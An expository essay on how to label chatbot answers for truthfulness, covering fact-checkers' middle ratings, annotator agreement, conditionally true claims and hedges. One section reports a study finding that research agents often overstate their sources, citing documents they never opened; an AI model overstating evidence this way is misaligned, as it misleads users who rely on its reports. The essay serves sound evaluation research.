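Journalists have used middle labels for much longer than AI researchers have. The best-known scale is the "Truth-O-Meter" of the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, which has six ratings:

- **True**: accurate, with nothing significant missing.
- **Mostly True**: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information.
- **Half True**: partially accurate, but without important details or out of context.
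- **Mostly False**: has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression.
- **False**: not accurate.
- **Pants on Fire**: not accurate, and ridiculous.

The upper ratings depend largely on how much the speaker left out. The claim about Alice's elections could be Mostly True, Half True or Mostly False, depending on whether the lack of opponents counts as "additional information", an "important detail" or a "critical fact". The definitions include no test for telling these apart, so the editors have to decide. At PolitiFact, the reporter recommends a rating, which at least two senior colleagues, usually three, then discuss and can change. This probably makes PolitiFact's ratings more consistent with each other, but it can't do much to make them consistent with those of other organisations.

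The wording of the scale has also changed. The definition of Half True used to begin with a statement that is "accurate" and now begins with one that is "partially accurate". Alice's claim, which is entirely accurate, fits the old definition better. Mostly False used to be called Barely True. According to W. Gardner Selby of PolitiFact Texas, readers objected that "barely true" still means true and gives a deceptive statement credit for a small element of truth. PolitiFact Texas renamed the rating and applied the new name to its old verdicts. A researcher who had sorted the ratings into "true" and "false" by name would have had to move all of those verdicts from "true" to "false", even though nobody had re-examined the claims.

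Organisations also differ in how often they use a middle rating. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) converts the ratings of French and German fact-checkers to "true", "false", "partially true" or "other". It reports that about 37% of the claims from the German outlet Correctiv were rated partially true, compared with under 1% of those from the German service of the news agency AFP. The two may pick different claims to check, so this doesn't show that they would rate the same claim differently. But in a dataset that combines their ratings, the label "partially true" partly indicates which outlet checked the claim.

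Two studies compared fact-checkers' ratings of the same claims and reached conclusions that seem opposed. One of them, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Only about one statement in ten had a rating from both. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often in the range of Half True and Mostly False. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and describes this as well below what social scientists accept.

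Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program matched claims that were about the same thing in slightly different words. It found 749 Snopes claims with a match, and 521 of these (69.6%) had identical ratings. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to see why the ratings differed:

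- In 98 pairs, the organisations used different rating systems. Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam", which PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59, they focused on different aspects of the claim.
- In 57, the claims were similar but differed in a key detail.
- The remaining 14 included fact-checks from different times, and one real contradiction.

From this they conclude that the two organisations agree very well, with a single conflict in 749 claims.

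That conclusion holds for flat contradictions, but it doesn't show that graded ratings are reliable. One of the 59 pairs was about a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Snopes rated it False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because salaries had not changed since 2009 but the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. Lee and colleagues treat this as a difference in focus. It also reflects a decision that a middle label requires, which is how much credit to give a false claim for a related fact that is true.

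Leaving out the 57 pairs that were not really the same claim and the 98 with incompatible rating systems might give a fairer estimate. The ratings are then identical in 521 of the remaining 594 pairs, or about 88%. Even this may be too high, because a close reading of the 521 agreeing pairs might have found some that were not the same claim either. Unlike kappa, the 88% also doesn't correct for chance agreement, which would be high because most of the claims these organisations check are false.

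The two studies are compatible because they counted different things. Lim looked at claims by politicians, who often choose ambiguous wording on purpose, and counted any difference in rating, correcting for chance. Lee and colleagues looked at claims of every kind over six years and in the end counted only contradictions they could not otherwise explain. Together the studies suggest that professional fact-checkers rarely contradict each other about whether a claim is basically true or false, but often differ over where on the scale to put it.

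Bill Adair, who created the Truth-O-Meter, concedes in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that reducing a complicated fact-check to "Half True" is subjective, but he defends it as a service to people who won't read a thousand-word article. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, adds that readers can end up noticing only the rating, and that editors' standards may drift over the years.

### A middle label, or a marked error

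Adair's defence works well for newspapers, where readers can click through to the article explaining the rating. People who measure a chatbot's truthfulness usually publish only totals, so readers don't see the explanation. They could instead split each claim as far as is useful, then mark exactly what is wrong with any part that is still only partly true.

In WiCE's development set, 54.7% of the original sentences were partially supported, compared with 18.2% of the small claims they were split into. Splitting isolated a lot of fully supported material, but the number of partially supported items fell only from about 191 to about 173, because 349 sentences became 949 claims. These figures overstate how common partial support is in Wikipedia as a whole, since WiCE kept only 16% of the available sentences and removed those that an automatic checker could easily confirm.

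The scores of Walden and colleagues are more favourable. Most of their claims from Wikipedia biographies scored close to 0 or 1 after splitting. However, a language model assigned nearly all of these scores, and it may tend to give round numbers.

For the small claims that stayed partly supported, the WiCE annotators also marked the words that the source did not support. On average, they marked 25.2% of the words, or about three in a typical 12-word claim. In "Celsius set boiling at 100", for example, an annotator would mark "100". Marking takes extra time, but it shows readers where the error is and gives annotators who disagree something specific to discuss.

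The *share* of marked words is a poor measure of how serious an error is. In "The method outperforms all baselines", only "all" is wrong, which is one word in five, and it makes the whole claim false. Marking also fails completely for omissions, since nobody can underline a word that isn't there. An annotator therefore has to record different things for different problems:

| Problem left after splitting | Label for the claim | What to record with it |
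|---|---|---|
| A figure is nearly right | true within the tolerance, otherwise false | the correct figure |
| The claim is too strong | false | the excessive word and the version that the evidence supports |
| The claim is true but misleading | true | the false inference, as a separate claim |
| The answer is correct but incomplete | true | the missing points, against the answer as a whole |

With these rules, the "partially true" label is unnecessary. Readers can see whether a chatbot tends to exaggerate, get figures slightly wrong or leave things out, which they couldn't tell from a single count of "partially true" claims.

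One drawback of this approach is that "Alice has never lost an election" now counts as true, so a chatbot that misleads people with accurate statements could get an excellent score unless the report also gives the number of false inferences. Annotators also have to do more work per claim, and none of these studies tests whether they agree more often on the reason for a problem than on a middle label. If there is no money for the extra work, a middle label is still better than forcing every such claim into "true" or "false", as long as the guidelines specify which of the five problems it covers.

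For measuring truthfulness, marking the error still seems better, because the four problems can quickly be merged into "partially true" later, while recovering them from the merged label would require reading the claims again.

Most people who say "Water boils at 100 °C", as the boiling-point answer does, have ordinary pressure in mind, and most listeners understand them that way. This is a reason not to label the claim false under the table's rule for claims that are too strong, even though the evidence supports a weaker version, "at sea-level pressure". No such shared understanding applies to the reviewer's "all", which should have been "most".

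## Labelling claims that are true only under unstated conditions

"Water boils at 100 °C" is true at sea level but false at 1,900 metres, where water boils at about 93 °C. An annotator can't split the claim into a true part and a false part, because altitude determines whether the whole claim is true. Claims like this are conditionally true because they hold only under certain conditions but omit those conditions.

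Partially true claims behave differently. "In 1742 Anders Celsius set boiling at 100" has the right year and the wrong number wherever the reader lives. To tell the two kinds apart, an annotator can keep the wording fixed and change the situation. Let V(p, c) be the verdict on claim *p* in case *c*, where *c* can be any case that a reasonable reader might have in mind. The claim is conditionally true if there are two cases, c₁ and c₂, with

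V(p, c₁) = true and V(p, c₂) = false

A claim should be labelled conditionally true only if it holds in reasonable cases, because many false claims hold in some unusual case. "Water boils at 71 °C" is true on the summit of Everest, but hardly anyone would assume the claim was about Everest unless someone had mentioned it.

### What speakers leave out

Speakers commonly leave out five kinds of condition:

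| What is missing | Claim | True in this case | False in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "The legal drinking age is 18." | the United Kingdom | the United States |
| Time | "China is the world's most populous country." | 2020 | 2026 |
| Population | "Grapefruit is safe to eat." | most healthy adults | people taking certain cholesterol drugs |
| Normal circumstances | "Water boils at 100 °C." | a kitchen at sea level | a kitchen at 1,900 metres |
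| Definition of a word | "A tomato is a fruit." | "fruit" in botany | "fruit" in cooking |

A missing time is the easiest condition to fill in, because annotators can use the reference date. A missing place has no such default, because a chatbot may have users in more than one country. Missing definitions are easy to overlook, because an annotator with one meaning in mind may not notice another.

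Claims with relative words, such as "Birmingham is small", are borderline. Birmingham could be compared with any other town, so it is more useful to keep treating the claim as not truth-evaluable and to save the conditional label for claims that split into a few obvious cases.

### Generalisations with exceptions

Philosophers use the term "generics" for general statements that lack a word such as "all" or "most", for example "Birds fly". Most people accept this one even though penguins and ostriches can't fly. Generics as a whole can't be read as claims about most members of a group. People accept "Birds lay eggs" and reject "Birds are female", although only females lay eggs, so at least as many birds are female as lay eggs. No minimum percentage could make the first sentence true and the second false.

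On some theories, a generic such as "Birds lay eggs" describes the normal members of a kind. This example is a problem for those theories, since male birds are normal and lay no eggs. On other theories, a generic describes something characteristic of the kind. That fits the example better, but "characteristic" still needs to be explained.

Annotators don't need to settle this dispute. They can label "Birds fly" as true, note the exceptions, and label "All birds fly" as false. A conditional label would add little, because the obvious condition, "if the bird belongs to a species that can fly", repeats the claim. By contrast, the condition for the boiling point is informative because anyone can measure air pressure without boiling water. But "Birds fly" is a wrong answer if the user asked whether penguins can fly, because that question is about an exception.

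### Claims made from real searches

People who ask a question often don't know which conditions matter, so they don't state them. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, built a dataset from such questions and later named it AmbiFC. Crowd workers turned yes-or-no questions people had typed into a search engine into statements, changing as few words as possible. "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." The people who wrote FEVER's claims, by contrast, had a Wikipedia sentence in front of them.

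Other workers then read the relevant Wikipedia article in short sections and decided whether each section supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Two people read every section, and three more read it if either of the first two found evidence. In the final labels, 15% of the roughly 10,900 claims had at least one section that supported them and at least one that refuted them. This happened when the answer depended on context such as place or time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK and false in the US. In a sample of 500 claims, the largest group (27%) was about laws and expected behaviour, where the answer often depends on the country.

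The 15% probably leaves out many conditional claims, because both cases had to appear in the same article. An article that covered only American law would refute the claim about the drinking age and never support it.

Agreement among the annotators was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.361. It was 0.522 for article introductions, still below the 0.68 that FEVER reached using only introductions. The annotators disagreed about "supported" versus "neutral" on 20,366 sections, "refuted" versus "neutral" on 10,778, and "supported" versus "refuted" on 6,248. Most disagreements were therefore about whether a section was enough to judge the claim. One would expect this when a section describes one case and the claim doesn't say which case it is about, though it also happens when evidence is hard to find.

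The published version of *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) keeps every annotator's verdict instead of combining them into one label. It reports agreement as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.488 for whole passages, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier kappa but is also modest. Among passages with at least five annotations, about 20% drew a supporting verdict from one person and a refuting verdict from another (11.3% of those that nobody had flagged as unclear and 21.6% of the rest). This figure doesn't correct the earlier 15%, which is the share of claims for which different passages point in opposite directions.

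Seven annotators judged the claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" against a passage stating that keeping skunks is legal in Britain without a licence. Five chose "refuted", one chose "neutral" and one chose "supported". The passage settles the question only for Britain, but a majority vote would label the claim "refuted" without recording that condition.

In another case, the annotators judged whether Gibraltar's coins "can be used in the UK", given that the coins sometimes circulate there. Between them, they chose all three labels, because "can" might mean that people are able to spend the coins or that the law allows it. For the claim that recording a conversation is illegal in Illinois, the passage was about secret recording. Some annotators chose "refuted" because open recording is legal, and others chose "neutral" because the claim doesn't mention secrecy. With a conditional label,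 both groups could have written "true if the recording is secret".

Glockner and colleagues also tested whether missing conditions are associated with disagreement. One of them, trained in linguistics, sorted 384 pairs of claim and evidence by the kind of inference a reader needs to reach a verdict. On an earlier trial set of 20 pairs, two people's sorting had agreed with a kappa of 0.67. The team then estimated how much each kind of inference lowers agreement on the verdict, allowing for the length of the text and for words such as "not". A missing specification lowered agreement by 0.61 on the alpha scale, compared with 0.65 for a vague word and 0.38 for a presupposition. Together, all the factors explained about 37% of the variation in agreement.

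This correlation comes from a sample that they chose to cover rare combinations of verdicts, so it can't show how much disagreement overall comes from missing conditions. But another of their results supports the same explanation. In a set of especially ambiguous passages, annotators who had reached the same verdict agreed fairly well about which sentences mattered (alpha 0.565), but alpha fell to 0.264 when the comparison included everyone who had read the passage. People who disagreed had often relied on different sentences, as they would if each had a different case in mind. The paper also cites experiments by Cimpian and colleagues (2010) in which people interpreted generics inconsistently, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording.

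### When experts are told some of the conditions

If missing conditions cause disagreement, supplying them should reduce it. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts judged medical claims from Reddit. With each claim, they received the original post, ten summaries of randomised trials, and a short description of the population (who has the condition), the intervention (what they take or do) and the outcome (what it is supposed to change). They then chose one of six labels, which ranged from "refutes" to "supports" and included "inconclusive" and "no relevant abstracts".

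The experts still disagreed after three rounds with meetings to improve the guidelines. In the last round, kappa was 0.124 for verdicts based on the trials and −0.184, which is worse than chance, for optional verdicts based on the experts' own knowledge. But that round had only five claims, and 20 of the 25 verdicts based on the trials were "no relevant abstracts". With one label that common, chance agreement would be between 65% and 68% (assuming Fleiss's version of kappa). A kappa of 0.124 therefore means that pairs of experts agreed about 70% of the time, mostly that the trials weren't relevant to the claim.

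The experts' discussions are more informative than these numbers. A poster with ADHD wrote that herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle". The description specified the population (people with ADHD), the intervention (herbs) and the outcome (regulating the menstrual cycle). Some experts took "regulating" to mean reducing symptoms, while others took it to mean skipping menstruation. Another poster had read that pineapple juice is good for sinus problems, and the experts couldn't tell whether this meant immediate or gradual relief. Naming the three conditions didn't settle the meaning of "regulating" or the time frame for sinus relief.

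Experts would still have disagreed in some cases if the poster had stated more conditions. Suppose the poster had meant that the juice works within a few days. Joseph and colleagues consider that claim technically false, but experts might disagree about how serious the error is. One might call it a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help slowly, and another might call it a harmful falsehood. The experts often accepted each other's written explanations even when they had chosen different labels, which is a good reason to record the explanation along with the label.

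Joseph and colleagues suggest that a fact-checking system should ask people what they meant, as a doctor would. Someone labelling a finished answer usually can't do this. Joseph and colleagues also mention listing the questions one would have asked and checking the claim under each possible answer. An annotator can do that without the poster and record the result compactly as "true if C".

### Conditions that somebody removed

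A claim may lack a condition because the chatbot dropped it while summarising a source, or because the method that splits the answer into claims dropped it afterwards. Only the first is an error in the answer, so an annotator who notices a missing condition should first reread the sentence in the answer that the claim came from.

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) studied how to split medical answers, which are full of conditions, into separate claims. One sentence stated that if tests are rare or uncommon, "they" may recommend a specialist who knows such tests. FActScore's method split this into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." This turned the condition into two claims that the answer had never made and left the recommendation unconditional.

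MedScore uses a prompt with detailed instructions and eight worked examples to keep conditions attached to the claims it extracts. Two annotators checked the claims that MedScore, FActScore and VeriScore extracted from three chatbot answers, with a kappa of 0.68. They found that 17 of FActScore's 75 claims (23%) had lost a condition or modifier, compared with 4 of MedScore's 39 (10%). VeriScore lost none, but it extracted only ten claims, and it found no claims in 15% of the full set of 300 answers. Three answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but a prompt written to preserve conditions plausibly preserves more of them.

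Dropping a condition from a claim can also make it look better supported than it is. Huang and colleagues noticed that an overly general claim resembles many documents in a medical collection, so the checking model tends to mark it as true. For example, "See a specialist" is easy to support because many medical texts recommend specialists for something.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures how often seven research agents, systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations, overstate their sources. Its method, SmoothScore, extracts a report's main conclusions. One model searches the cited documents for support, and a second looks for limits and contradictions. A judge model then compares each conclusion with all this evidence and scores it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score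 of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

The table gives the lowest and highest shares across four sets of research questions.

| Agent | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
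| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Missing conditions account for only some of this, because the score also covers claims that hide mixed evidence and claims that combine several findings into one that nobody has tested. The relevant pattern is what Singha Roy and colleagues call "scope expansion", in which an agent turns a result from one setting into a general conclusion. For example, one report included the claim that models based on self-attention (the mechanism behind most language models) need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The cited evidence showed advantages only in particular comparisons, and the claim scored 4.

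The shares may also be too high. Two people scored 73 claims on the same scale as the judge model. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. Their kappa on whether a claim deserved at least a 3 was 0.62. But the first annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge model scored that high. The gap between Gemini Deep Research and GPT Sol is probably too large for this to explain, but the order of the agents in the middle of the table is less certain.

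Many of the missing qualifications were in documents that the agents had cited without opening. On one set of questions, GPT Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet opened 2%. When both agents received the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

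Annotators should treat the unstated limits of an experiment more strictly than an unstated condition like "at sea level", which readers can supply from general knowledge. Readers who have never heard of the experiment can't fill in its limits.

### When the answer includes an "if"

An answer can also state its condition openly, often with the word "if". Published rules differ on whether such sentences can be checked. Niwa and colleagues treat hypotheticals as unevaluable. Their definition covers any prospect or general statement that depends on an event the speaker doesn't claim happened.

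Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use the opposite rule. They train a model to attach a confidence level to each of its claims, and during training an automatic judge checks whether the claims are verifiable. The judge counts claims of the form "If X were to happen, then Y would occur" as verifiable because it can assess them for "logical consistency and plausibility". Their example is that the price of gold could drop if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The rule comes from *FactBench* (2024), a test of factual accuracy based on real requests to chatbots.

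The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* exclude hypotheticals unless the text attributes them to someone. "Analysts predict that gold would get cheaper" would stay in, but as a claim about what the analysts predict.

Neither of the two opposing rules works for every sentence. Read literally, Niwa and colleagues' definition covers "If you heat ice above 0 °C, it melts", which is well established. Liu and Wang's rule admits that sentence but sets a low standard, since a plausible claim can still be false. The gold example is also hard to prove false, because "could drop" is compatible with the price staying the same.

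The annotator would do better to ignore the word "if" and look at the evidence for the link between the condition and the result. When a law of physics or a statute establishes the link, the annotator can label the claim true or false today. A forecast about a single future event may have to stay unsettled until the event happens. "If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor" is advice, and the annotator should treat it like advice without an "if".

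In other sentences, "if" only specifies the place or the person. "If you live in the UK, the legal drinking age is 18" means the same as "In the UK, the legal drinking age is 18", and it is true. Discarding such sentences as hypothetical would be a bad mistake when scoring chatbots, because a chatbot that stated the condition would get no credit, while one that left it out might be labelled "true".

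### A separate label, or the asker's likely situation?

Without a conditional label, these claims get labels meant for other problems. The program in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* must return "conflicting evidence" whenever its judge finds passages both for and against a claim. A claim about the drinking age would get that verdict if one page covered British law and another covered American law, although both pages are correct and don't contradict each other. For datasets with only three labels, the program converts the verdict to "not enough information", even though the two pages together contain enough information to settle the claim. *FactBench* labels claims "undecidable" if they are ambiguous, partly correct or missing context, and counts them against the model. The "sometimes true" label in TruthfulQA is closer to a conditional label.

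The main alternative is to judge the claim by what the asker probably has in mind and use only the ordinary labels. *Fact-check?* (2026), which studies requests to verify social-media posts, takes a similar approach. It instructs an automatic checker to decide whether a careful reader would call the post's central claim true, and not to count missing context against the claim if the main assertion holds. A second, stricter field allows the verdict "mixed" when the core is correct but the framing is materially misleading.

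There is a good case for this approach. People normally leave out conditions that their listeners can supply, and an annotator who objected to every omission would be misreading ordinary language. Nearly every factual sentence depends on some unstated condition, so annotators who don't want to commit to a verdict could easily choose "true if C" instead. Writing a condition also takes longer than picking a label, and two annotators who both choose "true if C" may write different conditions, which somebody then has to compare.

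Annotators have to guess the asker's situation, and they will probably picture someone like themselves. A British and an American annotator who both check "The legal drinking age is 18" can agree about the law in both countries and still choose opposite labels. The medical experts guessed differently about what a post's writer meant, even though they had the whole post to read. A guess based on the typical user can also hide the cases that matter most. "Grapefruit is safe to eat" is true for most people who ask, but labelling it true could harm someone who takes a drug that interacts with grapefruit.

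Recording the condition also makes the label easier to reuse. Someone who wants a score for American users can change "true if the user is in the UK" to "false" without checking the claim again, but wouldn't know that a plain "true" needed changing. None of these studies tested whether annotators agree more often when they can choose "true if C", so the case for the label depends mainly on the information it keeps. That seems enough to justify using it when the asker's situation is unclear. When the question makes the situation clear, the annotator should judge the claim in that situation.

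### A procedure for conditional claims

An annotator can combine the two approaches in four steps:

1. Name the condition. Write down one reasonable case in which the claim is true, one in which it is false, and what differs between them. If there is no such pair, the claim isn't conditional.
2. Ask whether the question, or the rest of the answer, fixes the condition. If it does, label the claim true or false for that case and stop.
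3. Ask whether the usual case satisfies the condition. If it doesn't, label the claim false and mention the exception in a note.
4. If the usual case does satisfy the condition, or if there is no usual case, label the claim "true if C". Record C in words that somebody else could check, and record what the usual case is.

The third step keeps ordinary errors from being labelled conditionally true. If someone asks for the boiling point of water and a chatbot answers "71 °C", the claim is false, even though it would be true at the summit of Everest.

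The answer "The legal drinking age is 18" is true if the question is about the UK and false if it is about the United States. If the question names no country, a chatbot with users all over the world has no usual country to assume, so the label is "true if the user is in a country with a limit of 18, such as the UK".

The condition for claim 1 of the boiling-point answer, "Water boils at 100 °C", is air pressure, which is lower in a kitchen at 1,900 metres than in one at sea level. The user asked about the boiling point of water without mentioning a place. Claim 4 gives a lower temperature for Everest, so a careful reader could work out that 100 °C doesn't hold everywhere, but the answer never specifies where it does. The usual case satisfies the condition, because most people live at altitudes where water boils close to 100 °C. If the user had asked about cooking in La Paz, at about 3,600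 metres, the second step would have given the label "false".

The annotator still has to decide how precisely to state the condition. With a tolerance of one degree, the acceptable range is roughly 980 to 1,050 hectopascals according to standard vapour-pressure tables, which covers altitudes up to about 300 metres in ordinary weather. The condition doesn't need to mention the water's purity, because even very salty cooking water boils within a degree of pure water. The label for claim 1 is therefore "true if the air pressure is close to its sea-level value of 1,013 hectopascals", with a note that this condition is usually met.

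## Labelling hedged claims and refusals to answer

A hedged claim contains a qualification that weakens either the claim or the speaker's commitment to it, whereas a conditional claim lacks a qualification that it needs. Claim 4 of the boiling-point answer, "I think water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest", has one hedge of each kind. "About" makes the claim easier to satisfy, because 71 °C now fits as well. "I think" only shows how sure the chatbot is.

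### What a hedge modifies

| What the hedge modifies | Example | What has to be true, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | "Aspirin may cause stomach bleeding." | Aspirin is able to cause bleeding. |
| The amount | "Water boils at about 70 °C on Everest." | The temperature is close to 70 °C. |
| The frequency | "Flights are often late." | A large enough share of flights is late. |
| The speaker's confidence | "I think the Yarra flows through Melbourne." | The speaker holds this opinion. |
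| The source | "According to Live Science, water boils at 68 °C on Everest." | Live Science gives this figure. |

Hedges on amount and frequency change what the evidence has to show. Before looking up the figures, the annotator should decide how close a number must be to count as "about" and how frequent an event must be to count as "often". An annotator who sees the figures first may be tempted to stretch "about" to fit them.

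A hedge that attributes a statement to a source contains two claims. Suppose a chatbot says that, according to Live Science, water boils at 68 °C on Everest. The claim about Live Science is true, because Live Science does give that figure. The claim about Everest is false under the evidence standard used here, which puts the boiling point at 70 to 72 °C. If the user asked about Everest and got only this sentence, the chatbot was offering 68 °C as its answer, and both claims need a label. If the chatbot went on to say that the figure is too low, it was only reporting what Live Science says.

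"May" is the hardest of these words because it has two uses. "Aspirin may cause stomach bleeding" describes an effect of aspirin, which medical studies can confirm. "The pain may come from a pulled muscle" mostly means the speaker doesn't know the cause. Replacing "may" with "can" usually shows which use is meant. "Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding" keeps its meaning, while "The pain can come from a pulled muscle" becomes a general remark about pain.

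A claim that something may happen is also hard to refute. "That loose stair carpet may cause a fall" is true even if somebody nails the carpet down the next day and nobody ever trips on it. The lack of a fall therefore doesn't make the claim false, and the annotator has to look for evidence about whether such a carpet is dangerous.

"Could" is just as ambiguous. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) gives examples of three uses. A surgeon who "could finally see the tumor" did see it. Foreigners who "could become hostages" might or might not become hostages. A president who "could call" up reservists without asking Congress had the power to do so, but may or may not have used it. A program that looked up "could" in a list of hedges would treat all three alike.

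"I think" is literally about the speaker, but people rarely use it that way when they answer a question. If someone asks which city the Yarra flows through and hears "I think Melbourne", the answer is about the river. If the river flowed through Sydney instead, most people would call the answer wrong, even if the speaker believed it.

### Three policies

Annotators can ignore a hedge and judge the remaining claim, judge the sentence as worded, or record separately whether the claim is true and how strongly the answer commits to it. The table shows the result of each policy for claim 4 and for a false version of it.

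| Policy | "I think water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest." | "I think water boils at about 85 °C on the summit of Everest." |
|---|---|---|
| Strip every hedge | true only if the scheme tolerates an error of one degree | false |
| Judge the wording | true if the chatbot thinks so | true if the chatbot thinks so |
| Record both | true, stated as probable | false, stated as probable |

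Stripping hedges is quick, and it stops a chatbot from avoiding a "false" label by adding "I think". SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, applies this policy to wrong answers, marking an answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect even if the model hedged the contradiction. But stripping "about" makes a claim more exact than the one the chatbot made, and stripping "may" from the aspirin sentence leaves the much stronger claim "Aspirin causes stomach bleeding". The policy also gives a cautious wrong answer and a confident wrong answer the same label.

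Judging the wording handles "about", "often" and the aspirin sentence correctly. It fails on "I think", because both versions of claim 4 come out true as long as the chatbot holds the opinion. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough test of that by having a model answer the same question 20 more times and estimating its confidence from how many of the new answers agree with the original. A model that gave 85 °C every time would count as fully confident, and a literal-minded annotator would have good grounds to label "I think it's 85 °C" true, even though the user would have the wrong temperature.

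Recording both, as suggested earlier for claim 4, is the best option, provided that only confidence hedges go into the second record and words such as "about" stay in the claim. The second record takes extra time, and someone who only wants the share of true claims can skip it and ignore the confidence hedges. TruthfulQA instead has separate labels for qualified answers.

### Grading commitment: FactBank

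FactBank, the annotated news collection described earlier, uses the best-known scheme for recording commitment. Its annotators grade each event from the point of view of each source that mentions it. For example, when a newspaper reports that Slobodan Milosevic's son said his father had been murdered, the son presents the murder as certain, but the newspaper doesn't present it as either true or false, so the annotators grade it "uncommitted" for the newspaper.

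The verb used to report a claim shows whether the writer is committed to it. A writer who says that a company "knew" it would double its assets accepts that it would happen, while one who says that the company "said" it would is uncommitted. Similarly, a chatbot commits itself to a discovery if it writes "Live Science discovered", but not if it writes "Live Science says".

Saurí has annotators choose between the values by continuing the sentence with a weaker or stronger denial and checking whether the speaker would then be contradicting themselves.

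| Value | "… but it certainly isn't so" | "… but it probably isn't so" | "… but possibly it isn't so" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | odd | odd | odd |
| Probable | odd | odd | fine |
| Possible | odd | fine | fine |
| Uncommitted | fine | fine | fine |

Claim 4 has the value "probable" because people would normally say "I think water boils at about 70 °C up there, but possibly it doesn't", but not "I think it does, but it probably doesn't". This agrees with the guidelines' treatment of "I think". Words such as "may", "might" and "perhaps" usually indicate "possible".

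The test requires no knowledge of physics, and the true and false versions of claim 4 get the same value. FactBank's annotators also judge each sentence on its own. That rule needs changing for chatbot answers, because an opening line such as "I'm not certain about any of this" applies to everything after it.

### Parliamentary speech

Whereas FactBank reduces commitment to a single value, Goldin and colleagues annotate it in several layers, which they applied to 4,987 Hebrew sentences from the Israeli parliament. To record the speaker's stance, annotators grade confidence as high, middle or low, mark whether the sentence is positive or negative, and note any source that the speaker cites. Another layer marks hedging words such as "approximately", "often", "many" and "up to", and a further one records whether a number is accurate, an estimate or deliberately obscure. The scheme therefore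 records most of the kinds of hedge in this section's first table separately.

Three linguists independently annotated 100 of the sentences. They found the same set of claims in only 65, and the researchers measured agreement on those.

| Layer | All three identical | Two of three identical | All different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 35.4% | 41.5% | 23.1% |
| Quantities | 67.7% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Time expressions | 92.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

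The stance figure is low partly because the measure is strict. Annotators counted as identical only if they matched on every feature in the layer, down to the exact characters they had marked. The percentages also don't correct for chance agreement. Goldin and colleagues give a kappa of 0.58 for whether a claim is worth checking, but they don't report an agreement figure for the hedging layer. Their results show that a detailed record of stance is hard to reproduce, but they don't show how well people would agree on a simple choice between high, middle and low.

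*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tests that more closely. Two raters sorted model answers into "hedged" ("I think", "might"), "qualified" ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) and "assertive" ("definitely"). Their kappa was 0.498. After they reread the definitions and scored the answers again, it was 1.0 on 359 answers. A perfect score is believable here because the rule is close to a word list, though it would be suspicious in most annotation work. The categories are odd, because "The river is likely the Yarra" gets the same code as "The river is the Yarra", whereas FactBank would grade the first as probable and the second as certain.

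Language models can also do the grading. Liu, Yona and colleagues had a model score how decisively each assertion is worded, from 0 to 1. On 300 short answers with hedge phrases added, its scores correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of the same phrases. An earlier prompt for the same task reached only 0.21, so anyone who automates this step should test the prompt first. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities, so a model annotator could record more commitment than a human reader would perceive.

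### When a "probably" turns out to be wrong

Suppose a chatbot says a bridge was probably finished in 1932, but it was actually finished in 1931. The claim about the date is false. That doesn't show that "probably" was a mistake, because a speaker who uses the word for claims with a 70% chance of being true should be wrong 30% of the time.

A set of claims hedged with "probably" can show whether the word was justified. If 14 of 20 such claims are true, "probably" corresponded to 70% accuracy in that set. Twenty claims give only a rough estimate. If the claims are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, while 140 true claims out of 200 would narrow it to about 63% to 76%. Gross misuse can be detected with fewer claims. If only 4 of the 20 were true, the word would be hard to justify, since 20 independent claims with an even chance of being true would include four or fewer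 true ones less than 1% of the time.

Each claim gets an ordinary truth label, so the bridge claim is labelled false. The main practical reason to record commitment as well is to be able to check the hedges later as a group.

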